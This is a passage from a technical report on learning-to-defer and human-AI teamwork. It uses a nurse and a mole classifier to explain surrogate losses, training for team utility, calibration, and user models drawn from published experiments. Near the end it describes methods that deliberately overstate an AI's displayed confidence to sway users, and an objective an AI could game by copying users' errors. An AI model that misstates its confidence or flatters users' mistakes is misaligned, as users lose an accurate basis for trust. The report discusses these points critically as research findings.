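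In one simulation with 1,000 training cases, where the lowest possible error rate was about 7.5%, the exact method reached 11.2% and the best earlier method 21.4%. For larger problems, the researchers propose a new surrogate:

−2 × log [ q(y) + 1(m = y) × q(pass) ]

When the nurse is right about a photograph, the new loss is small if either the correct label or "pass it on" has a large share. If the shares are 0.05 for the correct label and 0.90 for "pass it on", the new loss is 0.10. Mozannar and Sontag's loss is 3.10, because it penalises the classifier for a bad label that nobody will use. Minimising the new loss finds an error-free pair if the family contains one, but its inventors could not establish whether it is also consistent in the ordinary sense. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* provides losses with both properties.

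On real data, these refinements made little difference. *Who Should Predict?* compares seven methods on nine tasks with real human answers, including hate speech, chest X-rays and noisy photographs. The new surrogate did best on three tasks. A plain threshold on the classifier's confidence, which ignores the person's strengths and weaknesses, did best on four, though mostly by less than a percentage point. The threshold also beat the staged method, which the researchers recommend trying first, on six of the nine. This may be because people's accuracy on these tasks doesn't vary in ways a computer can predict from the case, which would make a single threshold close to the best rule.

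### When the person has limited time

So far we have assumed that the nurse can review any number of photographs. If she has time for only 5% of them, the software should send her those with the largest a(x) − p(x). This is the same as raising the charge c until only 5% of the photographs are worth sending to her.

A fixed limit on the share of cases deferred ignores changes in how busy the experts are. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for deferring a case depends on how busy the experts currently are, and the system learns when to defer from delayed feedback on cases it has already deferred. With several experts, the software must also choose among them, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* adds a separate penalty for each expert consulted.

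### Handing the rule to the person

In human-initiated deferral, the designer can still calculate the best allocation for every training case but can only recommend it or teach it. The screen might display "leave this one to the classifier", or the designer might choose photographs that show the nurse where the classifier does better than she does, as a later section describes. Charusaie and colleagues observe that such teaching reverses their own aim, because the person has to learn where the AI errs instead of the software learning where the person errs. Teaching also limits the rule to one the nurse can recognise and remember, whereas a software rejector can depend on thousands of pixels in any combination.

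Some designs fall between the two. In *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), the person always makes the decision, and the software chooses what information she sees. The paper describes an earlier system by Ma and colleagues that estimates, for each case, whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. When the estimate favours the person, the system withholds the AI's recommendation or shows it only after she has answered.

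The strongest reason to let the person choose which cases to hand over is that she may have information the software lacks. Charusaie and colleagues give the example of a doctor who can read the patient's medical records while the AI has only the X-ray. Such information helps the doctor with the cases she receives, but the rejector cannot use it to decide which cases to send her. Mozannar and Sontag call this the hard part of the task.

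Suppose the classifier labels a certain kind of mole "harmless" and is right 92% of the time. One patient in five tells the nurse that the mole has grown. The classifier is right 68% of the time for these patients and 98% of the time for the others. The nurse is right 90% of the time in both groups, and her threshold is still 87.5%. Software that receives only photographs can't tell the groups apart, so it assigns every case to the classifier because 92% is above the threshold. Team utility is then 4 × 0.92 − 3 = 0.68. If the nurse chooses, she can judge the moles that have grown herself, for 0.50 each, and accept the classifier's label on the rest, for 0.92 each, which averages 0.84.

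To get this gain, she needs to know that growth makes the classifier less reliable, without distrusting it in general. If she judges every photograph herself, the average is 0.50, worse than with the software's allocation. If she correctly handles the moles that have grown but rejects some of the classifier's good answers on the others, her advantage disappears once she rejects about 46% of those good answers. The clinic could add a box for "has it grown?" to the form and retrain the software with the answers. The nurse's private information therefore gives her an advantage mainly when it is hard to enter in a form or nobody has thought to ask for it.

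The nurse can also adjust when conditions change, whereas the rejector keeps using its old estimates until someone refits it. But she will notice new errors only if she learns the correct diagnoses, and a patient the classifier wrongly sent home may not come back for a year. Her own accuracy can change too, which is the subject of *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

Where the law holds the nurse responsible for every decision, she needs the final say regardless, but that doesn't improve how she divides cases between herself and the AI.

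However, a person may not be able to tell when the classifier is better than she is. *Who Should Predict?* argues for machine-initiated deferral for this reason. It cites studies in which people who received an AI's answer as a second opinion relied on it too much when it was wrong, and it notes that such teams rarely did better than the person or the AI alone. Later, this report covers experiments that directly compare machine-initiated deferral with letting the person decide.

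### How the allocation changes the person's accuracy

The system loss takes a(x) as given. The software estimates it from the person's answers to ordinary cases she worked through alone, and the rule assumes she will be just as accurate on the cases it sends her. Two experiments have tested this assumption.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, many of which wind or heat had triggered with no animal present. Their software passed on about 1% of the photographs, those on which the AI's score fell in an uncertain middle range. The researchers estimated that this would reduce the monthly work of volunteers from 302 hours to about three. They then showed 80 of these difficult photographs to 198 people, who had to judge whether each contained an animal. Each photograph came with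 one of four messages, and the average accuracy without the AI's prediction was:

| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |

Just learning that the software had passed on the photograph raised people's accuracy by 3.5 points. The researchers suspect that people expected a hard photograph and looked more carefully, but they did not measure how long people looked. The nurse's solving cost shifts her threshold by only 2.5 points, so an effect of 3.5 points could change who should decide a case.

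The other two messages included the AI's prediction, either alone or with a statement that it had deferred. Across all conditions, accuracy was 57.8% when people saw the prediction and 60.2% when they did not. The drop came from photographs that the AI had got wrong, where people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, 8.7 points less than with no message. On photographs that the AI had got right, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points.

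The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would help only if the AI was right on more than about 63% of the photographs. The AI was right on 57.7% of the full set that the software passed on, so withholding the prediction would still be slightly better. This suggests a general problem for machine-initiated deferral, since the software passes on the cases where its prediction is least useful. The nurse who sees every photograph, by contrast, sees mostly good predictions. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would carry over to other data or to people with more expertise.

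*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that deferral methods can send people a disproportionate number of cases from rare classes, because the classifier is less confident about classes with few training examples. The paper tested three methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training data. When set to defer about 10% of all cases, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. A second experiment used photographs of galaxies, which people sort into "smooth" and "non-smooth". With the surrogate from *Who Should Predict?*, making one class artificially rare in training raised its share of the deferred photographs from 51% to 90%.

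To find out whether this matters, they asked people to classify 150 galaxies each. One group saw equal numbers of both classes, a second saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth ones. Nobody received any feedback or learned the proportions. The researchers analysed 226 of the 300 people they recruited, leaving out those who had switched away from the browser tab more than once. The two figures marked "about" follow from the overall averages:

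| Group | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People in the skewed groups were better on the rare class and worse on the common one. Because nine out of ten of their photographs belonged to the common class, their overall accuracy was about 65%, compared with 75% in the third group. If both classes count equally, the three groups are nearly level, at 75%, 74% and 72%, and group by itself had no statistically significant effect.

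When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, people answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time, as if they expected the two answers to come up about equally often. Pesenti and colleagues compare this to students in a multiple-choice exam who grow uneasy after a row of identical answers and change one. In the skewed groups, a switch to the other answer was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of the same answer, though they call this analysis exploratory. They suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven, but they did not test whether this helps. A nurse who regularly learns the correct diagnoses might also adjust without being told.

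An effect of this size can make even the best rule assign cases to the wrong decision-maker. Suppose a person is right on 72% of smooth galaxies in a balanced set, the AI is right on 66%, and the charge for her time is 0.025 as before. The AI's accuracy is below the threshold of 69.5%, so the software sends her the smooth galaxies. If they then fill 90% of her set and her accuracy falls to 62%, the threshold drops to 59.5%, and the AI should have kept them. The software therefore needs an estimate of her accuracy under the allocation it is about to choose. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) includes one such dependence in its method, with accuracy falling as a person's workload accumulates, but its people are simulated.

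Letting the nurse see every photograph removes the skew the software creates, but the natural mix may be skewed too, for example if only 3% of the moles in a screening programme are dangerous. Pesenti and colleagues cite studies of airport security and breast-cancer screening in which people missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare, the opposite of what happened with the galaxies. The clinic can't assume that either pattern applies to moles, so it would have to measure her accuracy on the mix of photographs she will see.

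## Users who go by the AI's stated confidence

In the simplest user model, which Bansal and colleagues use to train classifiers, the user follows the threshold rule exactly. She sees the AI's answer first, believes its stated confidence, and is equally accurate on every case. If the nurse behaves like this, the designer can work out from the confidence values alone which answers she will accept, and train the classifier to account for her choices.

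### Why a less accurate classifier can be the better teammate

The classifier's errors matter only on the answers the nurse accepts, which are those marked 0.875 or higher. Suppose half of the photographs show flat moles and half show raised moles. The clinic can buy one of two classifiers, each of which states its true accuracy on each kind as its confidence:

| | Flat moles | Raised moles | Average accuracy | Team utility |
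|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.50 |
| Second classifier | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 0.65 |

The first classifier is no use to the nurse because she never accepts its answers. With the second, she accepts the answers on flat moles, gaining 0.80 on each, and judges the raised moles herself, gaining 0.50 on each.

Bansal and colleagues also show, with a drawing of points in two colours, that the most accurate classifier is not always the best for the team. The classifier must separate the colours with a straight line. The user accepts its labels for points far from the line and labels the points near it without its help. The most accurate line runs close to one group of points, A, so the user has to label that group. A second line mislabels another group, B, but is far enough from A that the user can accept the correct labels there without doing any work. Team utility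 is higher with the second line.

In the earlier example of joint fitting, the less accurate classifier helped because it was strong where the nurse was weak. Here the nurse is equally good at both kinds of mole, and the gain comes from having more answers reliable enough to accept. In both examples, the trade-off arises only because neither classifier is good at everything.

### Training for team utility

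Most classifiers learn by minimising log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. Every training case affects this loss, including those the user would solve herself. Bansal and colleagues replace it with the team's utility. Let p_y be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and p, as before, the confidence in the label it actually returns. If the user accepts, they take p_y as the probability that the final decision is right, so the utility of a training case is:

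(1 + β)p_y − β, if p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

(1 + β)a − β − λ, otherwise

Training minimises the negative of this amount. In their main experiments, the human is always right (a = 1), solving costs half as much as a right decision is worth (λ = 0.5), and an error loses 1 (β = 1). The threshold is then 0.75, and with two classes the utility looks like this:

| Probability given to the correct label | What the user does | Utility |
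|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | Accepts a wrong answer | −1 to −0.5 |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | Solves the case | 0.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | Accepts a right answer | 0.5 to 1 |

The middle row causes the same problem in training as an error count. Small changes in the classifier's weights leave the utility at 0.5, so the gradient, which shows which way to adjust the weights, is zero. A classifier with random starting weights was uncertain about most cases, so nearly all of them fell in that row and the loss never changed.

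To get around this, the researchers first trained a classifier with log-loss until it converged, then switched to the new objective. By that point, many cases lie outside the flat region and supply a gradient. Cases still inside it supply none, so their predictions change only as a side effect of adjustments for other cases. Giving extra weight to the cases the user will accept does not easily solve the problem, because the classifier's own output determines which cases those are. In the researchers' initial analysis, alternating between weighting and training tended to make the results oscillate.

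### Expected and empirical utility

Bansal and colleagues report two measures. Expected utility is the average of the formula above over the test cases. Empirical utility uses the payoff table directly, so an accepted answer counts as 1 if right and −β if wrong, regardless of the AI's stated confidence.

The two can differ even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Suppose it gives a hundred answers a confidence of 0.80, and 80 of them are right. With β = 1, a user who accepts them all gains 80 and loses 20, so the empirical utility averages 0.60 per answer, more than the 0.50 she would get by solving the cases herself. But the formula gives each right answer 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and each wrong one 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, for an average of only 0.36.

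The gap comes from using p_y as the probability of a right decision. The classifier always returns the more probable label. Using p_y this way would be correct if the classifier instead drew its label at random, choosing "harmless" 80% of the time when it gave "harmless" a probability of 0.80. With these payoffs, the expected utility calculated from p_y favors accepting a calibrated answer over solving only when the answer is more than about 85% likely to be right, although the user gains from accepting it at 75%.

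The formula also gives a higher score to a classifier that overstates its confidence. If the classifier marked the same hundred answers 1.00 instead of 0.80, its expected utility would rise from 0.36 to 0.60, even though no label or decision would change. This example is evidence against Bansal and colleagues' claim that expected utility encourages calibrated confidence.

### What the experiments found

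The researchers used two artificial datasets and four real ones. Scenario1 reproduces the drawing with groups A and B, and Moons is a standard test with two curved classes. The real datasets cover German credit applications, credit risk (Fico), reoffending (Recidivism) and deaths in hospital (MIMIC). For each, they trained a linear classifier and a small neural network and averaged the results over 50 random divisions into training and test data. The table gives each measure for the ordinary classifier and then for the one trained on team utility, calculated from the changes they report:

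| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1, linear | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Scenario1, network | 100% → 90.0% | 0.826 → 0.906 | 0.854 → 0.911 |
| Moons, linear | 88.5% → 86.5% | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| Moons, network | 100% → 100% | 0.944 → 0.993 | 0.989 → 0.995 |
| German, linear | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
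| German, network | 75.2% → 71.6% | 0.530 → 0.503 | 0.618 → 0.562 |
| Fico, linear | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Fico, network | 72.5% → 48.1% | 0.472 → 0.500 | 0.574 → 0.500 |
| Recidivism, linear | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Recidivism, network | 67.4% → 50.6% | 0.467 → 0.500 | 0.521 → 0.500 |
| MIMIC, linear | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
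| MIMIC, network | 88.1% → 88.0% | 0.719 → 0.768 | 0.799 → 0.770 |

The Scenario1 results match the drawing. The linear classifier loses 16.5 points of accuracy but gains 0.102 in expected utility. (The paper's text gives the final expected utility as 0.606, but its table implies 0.626.) Empirical utility also rises, so the team does better with the less accurate classifier.

Expected utility rose in ten of the twelve rows. Empirical utility rose in only three, all on artificial data, and fell in all eight rows with real data. The two measures are much closer after training in most rows, as would happen if training had pushed the confidence of accepted answers towards 1. The network on Moons already labelled every case correctly, so most of its gain in expected utility must have come from higher confidence.

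On Fico and Recidivism, the final value is always 0.500, which is what a perfect human gets by solving every case alone. Bansal and colleagues confirm that the linear classifier on these datasets became uncertain about every case, so the user effectively no longer has an AI. They take this as a sign that some tasks may be better without one, since the ordinary classifier's expected utility on Fico (0.487) was below 0.5. But its empirical utility was 0.575, so a user who followed the threshold would have gained from having it. Training removed the classifier's good answers because the objective undervalued them.

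The MIMIC results need a different caution because only 13% of the patients died. A program that always answers "survives" is therefore right 87% of the time, and accepting that answer for every patient would score 0.74, close to the trained classifiers' 0.77.

Both of the researchers' changes to the payoffs also have to be judged against solving alone. When they lowered human accuracy (a) to 0.9 and then 0.8, the threshold fell to 0.65 and 0.55, and the gains in expected utility mostly grew. On Scenario1, the linear classifier's gain rose from 0.102 at a = 1 to 0.324 at a = 0.8. The gain on Fico rose from 0.013 to 0.133, and training no longer made the classifier uncertain about everything. But the measure put the ordinary Fico classifier's expected utility at only 0.257 at a = 0.8, while accepting all its answers would yield about 0.46, so the measure was too low by more than the reported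 gain.

A higher error penalty raised the threshold to about 0.92 at β = 5 and generally reduced the gains, which fell to zero on Scenario1 and MIMIC. German was an exception, with a gain of 0.118, but its expected utility rose only from 0.367 to 0.485, still below the 0.5 users would get by solving every case alone.

### The researchers' replies and extensions

Bansal and colleagues at first suspected that the mismatch arose because training had got stuck, so they reduced each real dataset to its two most informative features and searched exhaustively through linear classifiers. Expected utility rose on all six datasets, but empirical utility fell on five of them. When they maximised empirical utility instead, it improved on four test sets. The gains on MIMIC and Recidivism were only 0.005 and 0.007, and the losses on Fico and German came from overfitting, meaning that the chosen classifier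 fitted the training data too closely. Better classifiers for the team therefore exist in these families, but their advantage on the real data was tiny.

They defend expected utility as the standard measure for decisions under uncertainty, and as useful when the true outcome arrives late or has no clear label. But empirical utility better measures how the team would have done on these test sets. They also tried a loss that equals log-loss for accepted answers and is constant for the rest. This removes the benefit of overstating confidence on accepted answers, but it improved empirical utility only slightly, and not always.

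The user model can be relaxed in several ways. The designer could assume that the user accepts an answer above the threshold only with some probability, estimated from past behaviour. If the nurse accepts 80% of such answers and solves the other cases herself, the second classifier in the flat-and-raised example raises her average by 0.12 instead of 0.15. The designer could also assume that the user decides by features of the case, as drivers may learn to override Tesla's Autopilot in sun glare or bad weather. Training would then use the human's payoff for the cases she solves under that mental model, and the AI's payoff for the rest. Both changes may make training harder still. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), which trains AI on a different model of the user, calls the original work a promising proof of concept but counts rationality among its strong assumptions.

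Bansal and colleagues warn that the policy they studied can be dangerous in real use. A user who accepts every confident answer without thinking will also accept confident errors that appear when conditions change.

### Tests with people

Bansal and colleagues simulated the user and called for studies with people. Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) tested the broader claim that an AI that performs better alone may not help people more, in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*. They asked 78 professional annotators to draw boxes around every face in short videos so that software could blur them. One group worked without AI, one had a "restrained" AI that suggested only high-confidence boxes, and one had a "zealous" AI that suggested many more boxes and was wrong more often. On its own, the restrained AI had the higher F1 score, 93.4% against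 90.9%.

After human corrections, the two teams scored almost the same, at 96.9% and 96.8%. But annotators with the zealous AI took 0.73 hours per video, compared with 0.91 hours with the restrained AI and 1.05 hours alone, and they missed fewer faces. Deleting a false track takes two clicks, while adding a missing face can mean adjusting a box over many frames. The zealous AI was better for the team because its errors were quicker to fix.

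This supports the claim but not the user model or the training objective. The annotators saw no confidence values, and they could correct a suggestion as well as accept it or solve the case themselves. The zealous AI also used tracking software that Xu and colleagues had designed for human reviewers, so how readily it suggested boxes may not explain the whole saving.

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, varied the kinds of error an AI made while holding its accuracy constant. Volunteers judged whether blood vessels in videos of mouse brains were flowing or stalled, first alone and then with one of three simulated AIs. An AI that missed fewer stalls but raised more false alarms suited them, because they were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones and could reject the false alarms. Novices improved but did not reach the AI's accuracy.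 Whether the AI helped varied most among people who were about as accurate as it was. These results go against the assumption that a user is equally accurate on every case.

### Confidence values shaped for the user

Another approach changes the classifier's displayed confidence but not its labels. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, first recorded how 246 people used advice on four tasks, such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. Each person answered on a sliding scale, saw the advice, and could then move the slider, which they did only about half of the time. On the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, but people's accuracy rose only from 64% to 76%, which means many people were rejecting good advice.

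The researchers fitted one small neural network to predict whether a person would change her answer and another to predict by how much. They then looked for a way to adjust the displayed confidence so that the predicted final answers would be as accurate as possible. The adjustment could stretch the confidence and set a minimum for it, but could not change the recommended label. The best adjustment overstated confidence, which raised accuracy on nearly all tasks in a new experiment. In a further test in Britain on two of the tasks, people who saw the adjusted figures were 5.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the originals.

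If the nurse took the displayed confidence as accurate, overstating it could never help her, because it could only push answers she should refuse over her threshold. Overstating it helped the participants because they gave too little weight to advice that was usually better than their own judgment. They also received no feedback on individual questions, so they had no chance to discover the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that the method can mislead users and say it isn't ready for practical use. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) treats uncalibrated confidence as a risk to reduce.

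Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a rational user who weighs the AI's stated confidence against her own impression can be unable to make the best decisions, even when the AI is perfectly calibrated. They call a user rational if higher confidence from the AI, or a stronger impression of her own, never makes her less likely to choose the positive answer.

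Suppose the classifier gives 100 moles a 0.60 chance of being dangerous and another 100 a 0.80 chance, and both figures are calibrated. The nurse looks at each photograph first and feels either calm or uneasy:

| Stated chance of danger | Nurse calm | Nurse uneasy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50 moles, 55% dangerous | 50 moles, 65% dangerous |
| 0.80 | 20 moles, 40% dangerous | 80 moles, 90% dangerous |

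Perhaps ink on the skin sometimes raises the classifier's score, and the nurse recognises the ink. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she should refer every mole that makes her uneasy. When she is calm, she should refer moles marked 0.60 but not those marked 0.80, which looks absurd to someone who knows only the two numbers. If she refers all 70 moles that leave her calm, she is right on an average of 35.5 of them, compared with 39.5 under the best rule.

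Human alignment is the condition that rules this out. Let g be the strength of the nurse's own suspicion before she sees the AI's figure, and s the AI's stated chance of danger. The two are perfectly aligned if:

P(dangerous | g, s) ≤ P(dangerous | g′, s′) whenever g ≤ g′ and s ≤ s′

A rational user can then follow an optimal rule. If the inequality fails by at most α, some rational rule is still close to optimal. With a payoff of 1 for a right decision and −3 for a wrong one, that rule loses at most 10α compared with an optimal rule. This limit is loose. In the example, α is 0.15, so the limit is 1.5, but the loss averages 0.08 over the 200 photographs.

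The designer can achieve alignment by calibrating the classifier separately for each level of the nurse's own confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The screen would then show 0.55 or 0.40 when she is calm and 0.65 or 0.90 when she is uneasy. But she must look at every photograph and record her impression before she sees the number, so she saves less time. The method suits people who would form their own view anyway.

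Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared the four tasks Vodrahalli and colleagues had used, with data from 471 people. Seeing the AI's stated confidence helped people on every task, but they did better than the AI alone only at recognising cities, where alignment was closest. The tasks also differ in many other ways, so the researchers asked readers to treat the result with caution until someone had varied alignment within a single task.

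*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a randomly drawn card was red or black. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's stated confidence and could change their guess. The experimenters controlled alignment by biasing which cards each group saw. When players' first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

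The biased cards also changed what players knew, and the AI disagreed less often with players in the poorly aligned group, so they had fewer chances to correct a mistake. A cleaner comparison is between that group and a fourth, which saw cards with the same bias but received a multicalibrated confidence figure. Multicalibration reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but raised the share of best final guesses by only about two percentage points. The evidence for that gain was strong when the player's first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

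Alignment may also make a good rule easier to learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that under perfect alignment the best rule sets a threshold on the AI's stated confidence for each level of the user's own confidence. With four levels of user confidence and a hundred possible values for the AI's, a learner needs four thresholds instead of a separate choice for each of 400 combinations. They measure regret, the total utility a learner loses compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. Up to constant factors, worst-case regret over T cases grows at least as fast as √(400T) without alignment, and their algorithm's regret grows no faster than √(4T log T) with it.

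In tests on data from two studies with people, an algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could still do better than one that did not, as long as a weaker form of alignment held. These results describe how fast an algorithm can learn, not how fast a nurse does. They also assume the learner sees the correct answer after every case.

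## Users who go by their own confidence and habits

A nurse who has just looked at a mole knows roughly how sure she is of her own answer, and she may pay little attention to the figure the classifier displays. Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, build a user model on this. The user sees the AI's answer, but she decides whether to take it by comparing her confidence in her own judgment, C, with a personal threshold τ:

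keep her own answer if C > τ

accept the AI's answer if C ≤ τ

The rule is based on earlier studies in which people accepted AI advice more often when they were unsure of themselves. Neither the AI's label nor its stated confidence affects the choice, so this user would make the same choice about handing over a case without seeing either one.

The confidence rule can agree with the expected-utility rule, which is to accept when p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β), or equivalently when a ≤ p + λ/(1 + β). If the classifier is right on 80% of every kind of photograph and the nurse's confidence matches her accuracy, she should accept whenever she is at most 82.5% sure. She has to look at the photograph to know how sure she is, so accepting saves her less than the full effort of solving the case, and the best threshold is a little closer to 80%. The confidence rule goes wrong when the classifier is much better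 on some photographs than on others, or when she is sure of answers that are often wrong.

### Training on the cases where she is unsure

If the nurse uses the classifier only when she is unsure, its accuracy on the other photographs doesn't matter. A designer who knows the nurse's threshold should give a training case a weight of 1 if the nurse's confidence is at or below it, and 0 otherwise.

Usually he doesn't know the threshold, and it may change from day to day. Suppose he knows only how thresholds are distributed, and let F(C) be the probability that the threshold is below C. On a case where her confidence is C, she keeps her own answer with probability F(C) and accepts the AI's with probability 1 − F(C). The team's expected loss on that case is:

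F(C) × (her loss) + [1 − F(C)] × (the AI's loss)

Training the AI cannot change her loss, so the first term is a constant. To minimise the total, the designer minimises the AI's loss with each case weighted by:

w = 1 − F(C)

If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely, F(C) = C and the weight is 1 − C. A photograph on which the nurse is 60% sure then has a weight of 0.40, and one on which she is 95% sure has a weight of 0.05, so an error on the first counts eight times as much. With two classes, her confidence in the answer she picks should never be below 0.5, so the thresholds could instead be spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The weight is then 2(1 − C), which leads to the same classifier because every weight is doubled.

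These weights depend only on the user, so the designer can calculate them before training and then use ordinary training software. Training on stated confidence was harder because the classifier's output determined which answers the user would accept. The disadvantage of using these weights is that the designer needs the user's confidence on the training cases, or a good way to predict it.

Mahmood and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 invented college applicants. For three quarters of them, test scores mattered most to the correct decision, and for the rest, school grades did. The simulated decision-makers were right on 90% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one. The researchers tried five distributions of thresholds. Weights that matched the distribution always improved team accuracy over equal weights, and mismatched weights did too, except when most thresholds were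 either very low or very high. The simple weight 1 − C was a reasonable default.

The gain was larger when the ordinary AI had the same strengths as the people. When it was already strong where they were weak, the weights could add little.

A further simulation modeled people who were underconfident where they were accurate and overconfident where they weren't. Weighting by confidence then worked better than weighting by accuracy, which makes sense under the rule. If the nurse is right on only 70% of hairy-skin photographs but feels 95% sure of her answers, she will rarely accept help there, so training the classifier for those photographs is mostly wasted. The method adapts the classifier to her overconfidence but doesn't correct it.

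### What people did with the retrained AI

For an experiment with people, the researchers assembled 13,500 small photographs in ten classes. Five classes were easy objects, such as golf balls and parachutes, and five were dog breeds that people often confuse. To measure confidence, they had about nine people label each of 500 training photographs and used the share who agreed with the majority, rather than asking people how confident they felt. They then trained a program to predict that share for the other photographs.

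They also stopped training both AIs early, at around 65% accuracy, because full training would have made them so accurate that people had little to add. In the main experiment, 130 people labelled 18 photographs each, with advice from either the ordinary AI or the one trained with weights of 1 − C. The figures for people alone come from the earlier labelling, which used different photographs:

| Photographs | People alone | Ordinary AI alone | Team with ordinary AI | Weighted AI alone | Team with weighted AI |
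|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 82% | 63% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 55% | 71% | 64% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 68% | 67% | 75% |

The weighted AI was six points less accurate than the ordinary one, but people were seven points more accurate with it. The improvement came mainly from photographs on which the program predicted low confidence, where team accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. On the objects, people did well even though the AI was wrong more than a third of the time, as we would expect if they ignore advice when they feel sure. The researchers call the small gain on the objects insignificant.

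The best team was only two points better than the ordinary AI would have been alone, and a fully trained AI would have easily beaten the team. The experiment shows that weighting helps people who must keep the final say, but it gives little reason to involve them in this task.

People also didn't accept everything when they were unsure. If they had taken every answer about the dogs, they would have reached 61% with the ordinary AI and 71% with the weighted one, instead of 55% and 64%. A more direct measurement comes from Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They asked 121 people to read short summaries of company earnings calls and predict whether the share price would rise or fall over three days. Participants answered on a slider from −100 to 100, saw an AI's prediction, and then gave a final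 answer. The distance of the first answer from zero served as their confidence. The experimenters randomly described the AI's accuracy as 51% or 80%. When the AI contradicted people's first answer, they switched to its answer this often:

| Confidence in first answer | AI described as 51% accurate | AI described as 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 16.0% | 29.8% |
| At or below the median | 39.8% | 44.9% |

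People were clearly more willing to switch when they were less sure. But they still refused more than half of the contradicting advice, so a single sharp threshold near the median doesn't fit. Thresholds that vary between people and occasions could explain these rates, and the weight 1 − F(C) already allows for such variation. However, people who felt sure switched nearly twice as often when they believed the AI was more accurate. The threshold rule can't explain this because it depends only on the user's own confidence.

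### When disagreement lowers acceptance

People might also refuse advice when unsure because the AI has contradicted them on cases where they felt certain. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* turns this into a user model. As before, the user keeps her own answer when C > τ. Otherwise, she accepts the AI's answer with this probability:

probability of accepting = 1 − D

D is the share of the cases the nurse feels sure about in which the AI's answer differs from hers. If the AI contradicts her on 20% of those photographs, she accepts 80% of its answers on the rest. Each additional disagreement makes her less willing to accept its answers, whether or not the AI was right. Because D is an average over all the cases she feels sure about, the model describes a settled habit and leaves out how that habit develops from one case to the next.

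Let S be the share of cases on which she feels sure and E_sure her error rate on them. On the remaining cases, her error rate is E_own and the AI's is E_AI. The team's error rate is then:

S × E_sure + (1 − S) × [E_AI + D × (E_own − E_AI)]

The designer can influence only the part in square brackets. It falls when the AI makes fewer errors on cases where the user is unsure, and when the AI agrees with her more on cases where she is sure. The paper calls the first aim complementarity and the second alignment.

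Suppose the nurse feels sure about half of the photographs. She is right on 90% of those and 60% of the others. The clinic can choose from three classifiers:

| Classifier | Right when she is unsure | Disagrees when she is sure | Team right when she is unsure | Team right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrector | 85% | 40% | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| Imitator | 70% | 5% | 69.5% | 79.8% |
| Compromise | 80% | 10% | 78.0% | 84.0% |

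The corrector gives the best advice, but she rejects 40% of it. She accepts nearly all of the imitator's advice, which is less useful. The team does best with the compromise, even though it is neither the most accurate on the difficult photographs nor the most likely to agree with her on the easy ones.

The larger the AI's advantage over her on unsure cases, the more accuracy the team loses when she stops following it. For the corrector, the advantage is 25 points, so each extra point of disagreement lowers accuracy on those cases by a quarter of a point. For the imitator, the advantage is 10 points, and the loss is a tenth of a point.

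In the example, she is wrong on 10% of the photographs where she feels sure, so a perfect classifier would contradict her on 10% of them. She would then refuse a tenth of its advice where she feels unsure, and the team would be right on 96% of those photographs. If the classifier instead copied her mistakes where she feels sure and was perfect elsewhere, it would never contradict her on the sure cases, and the team would be right on 100% of the unsure ones. A designer can therefore score better on this objective by making the AI wrong on cases where the user feels sure.

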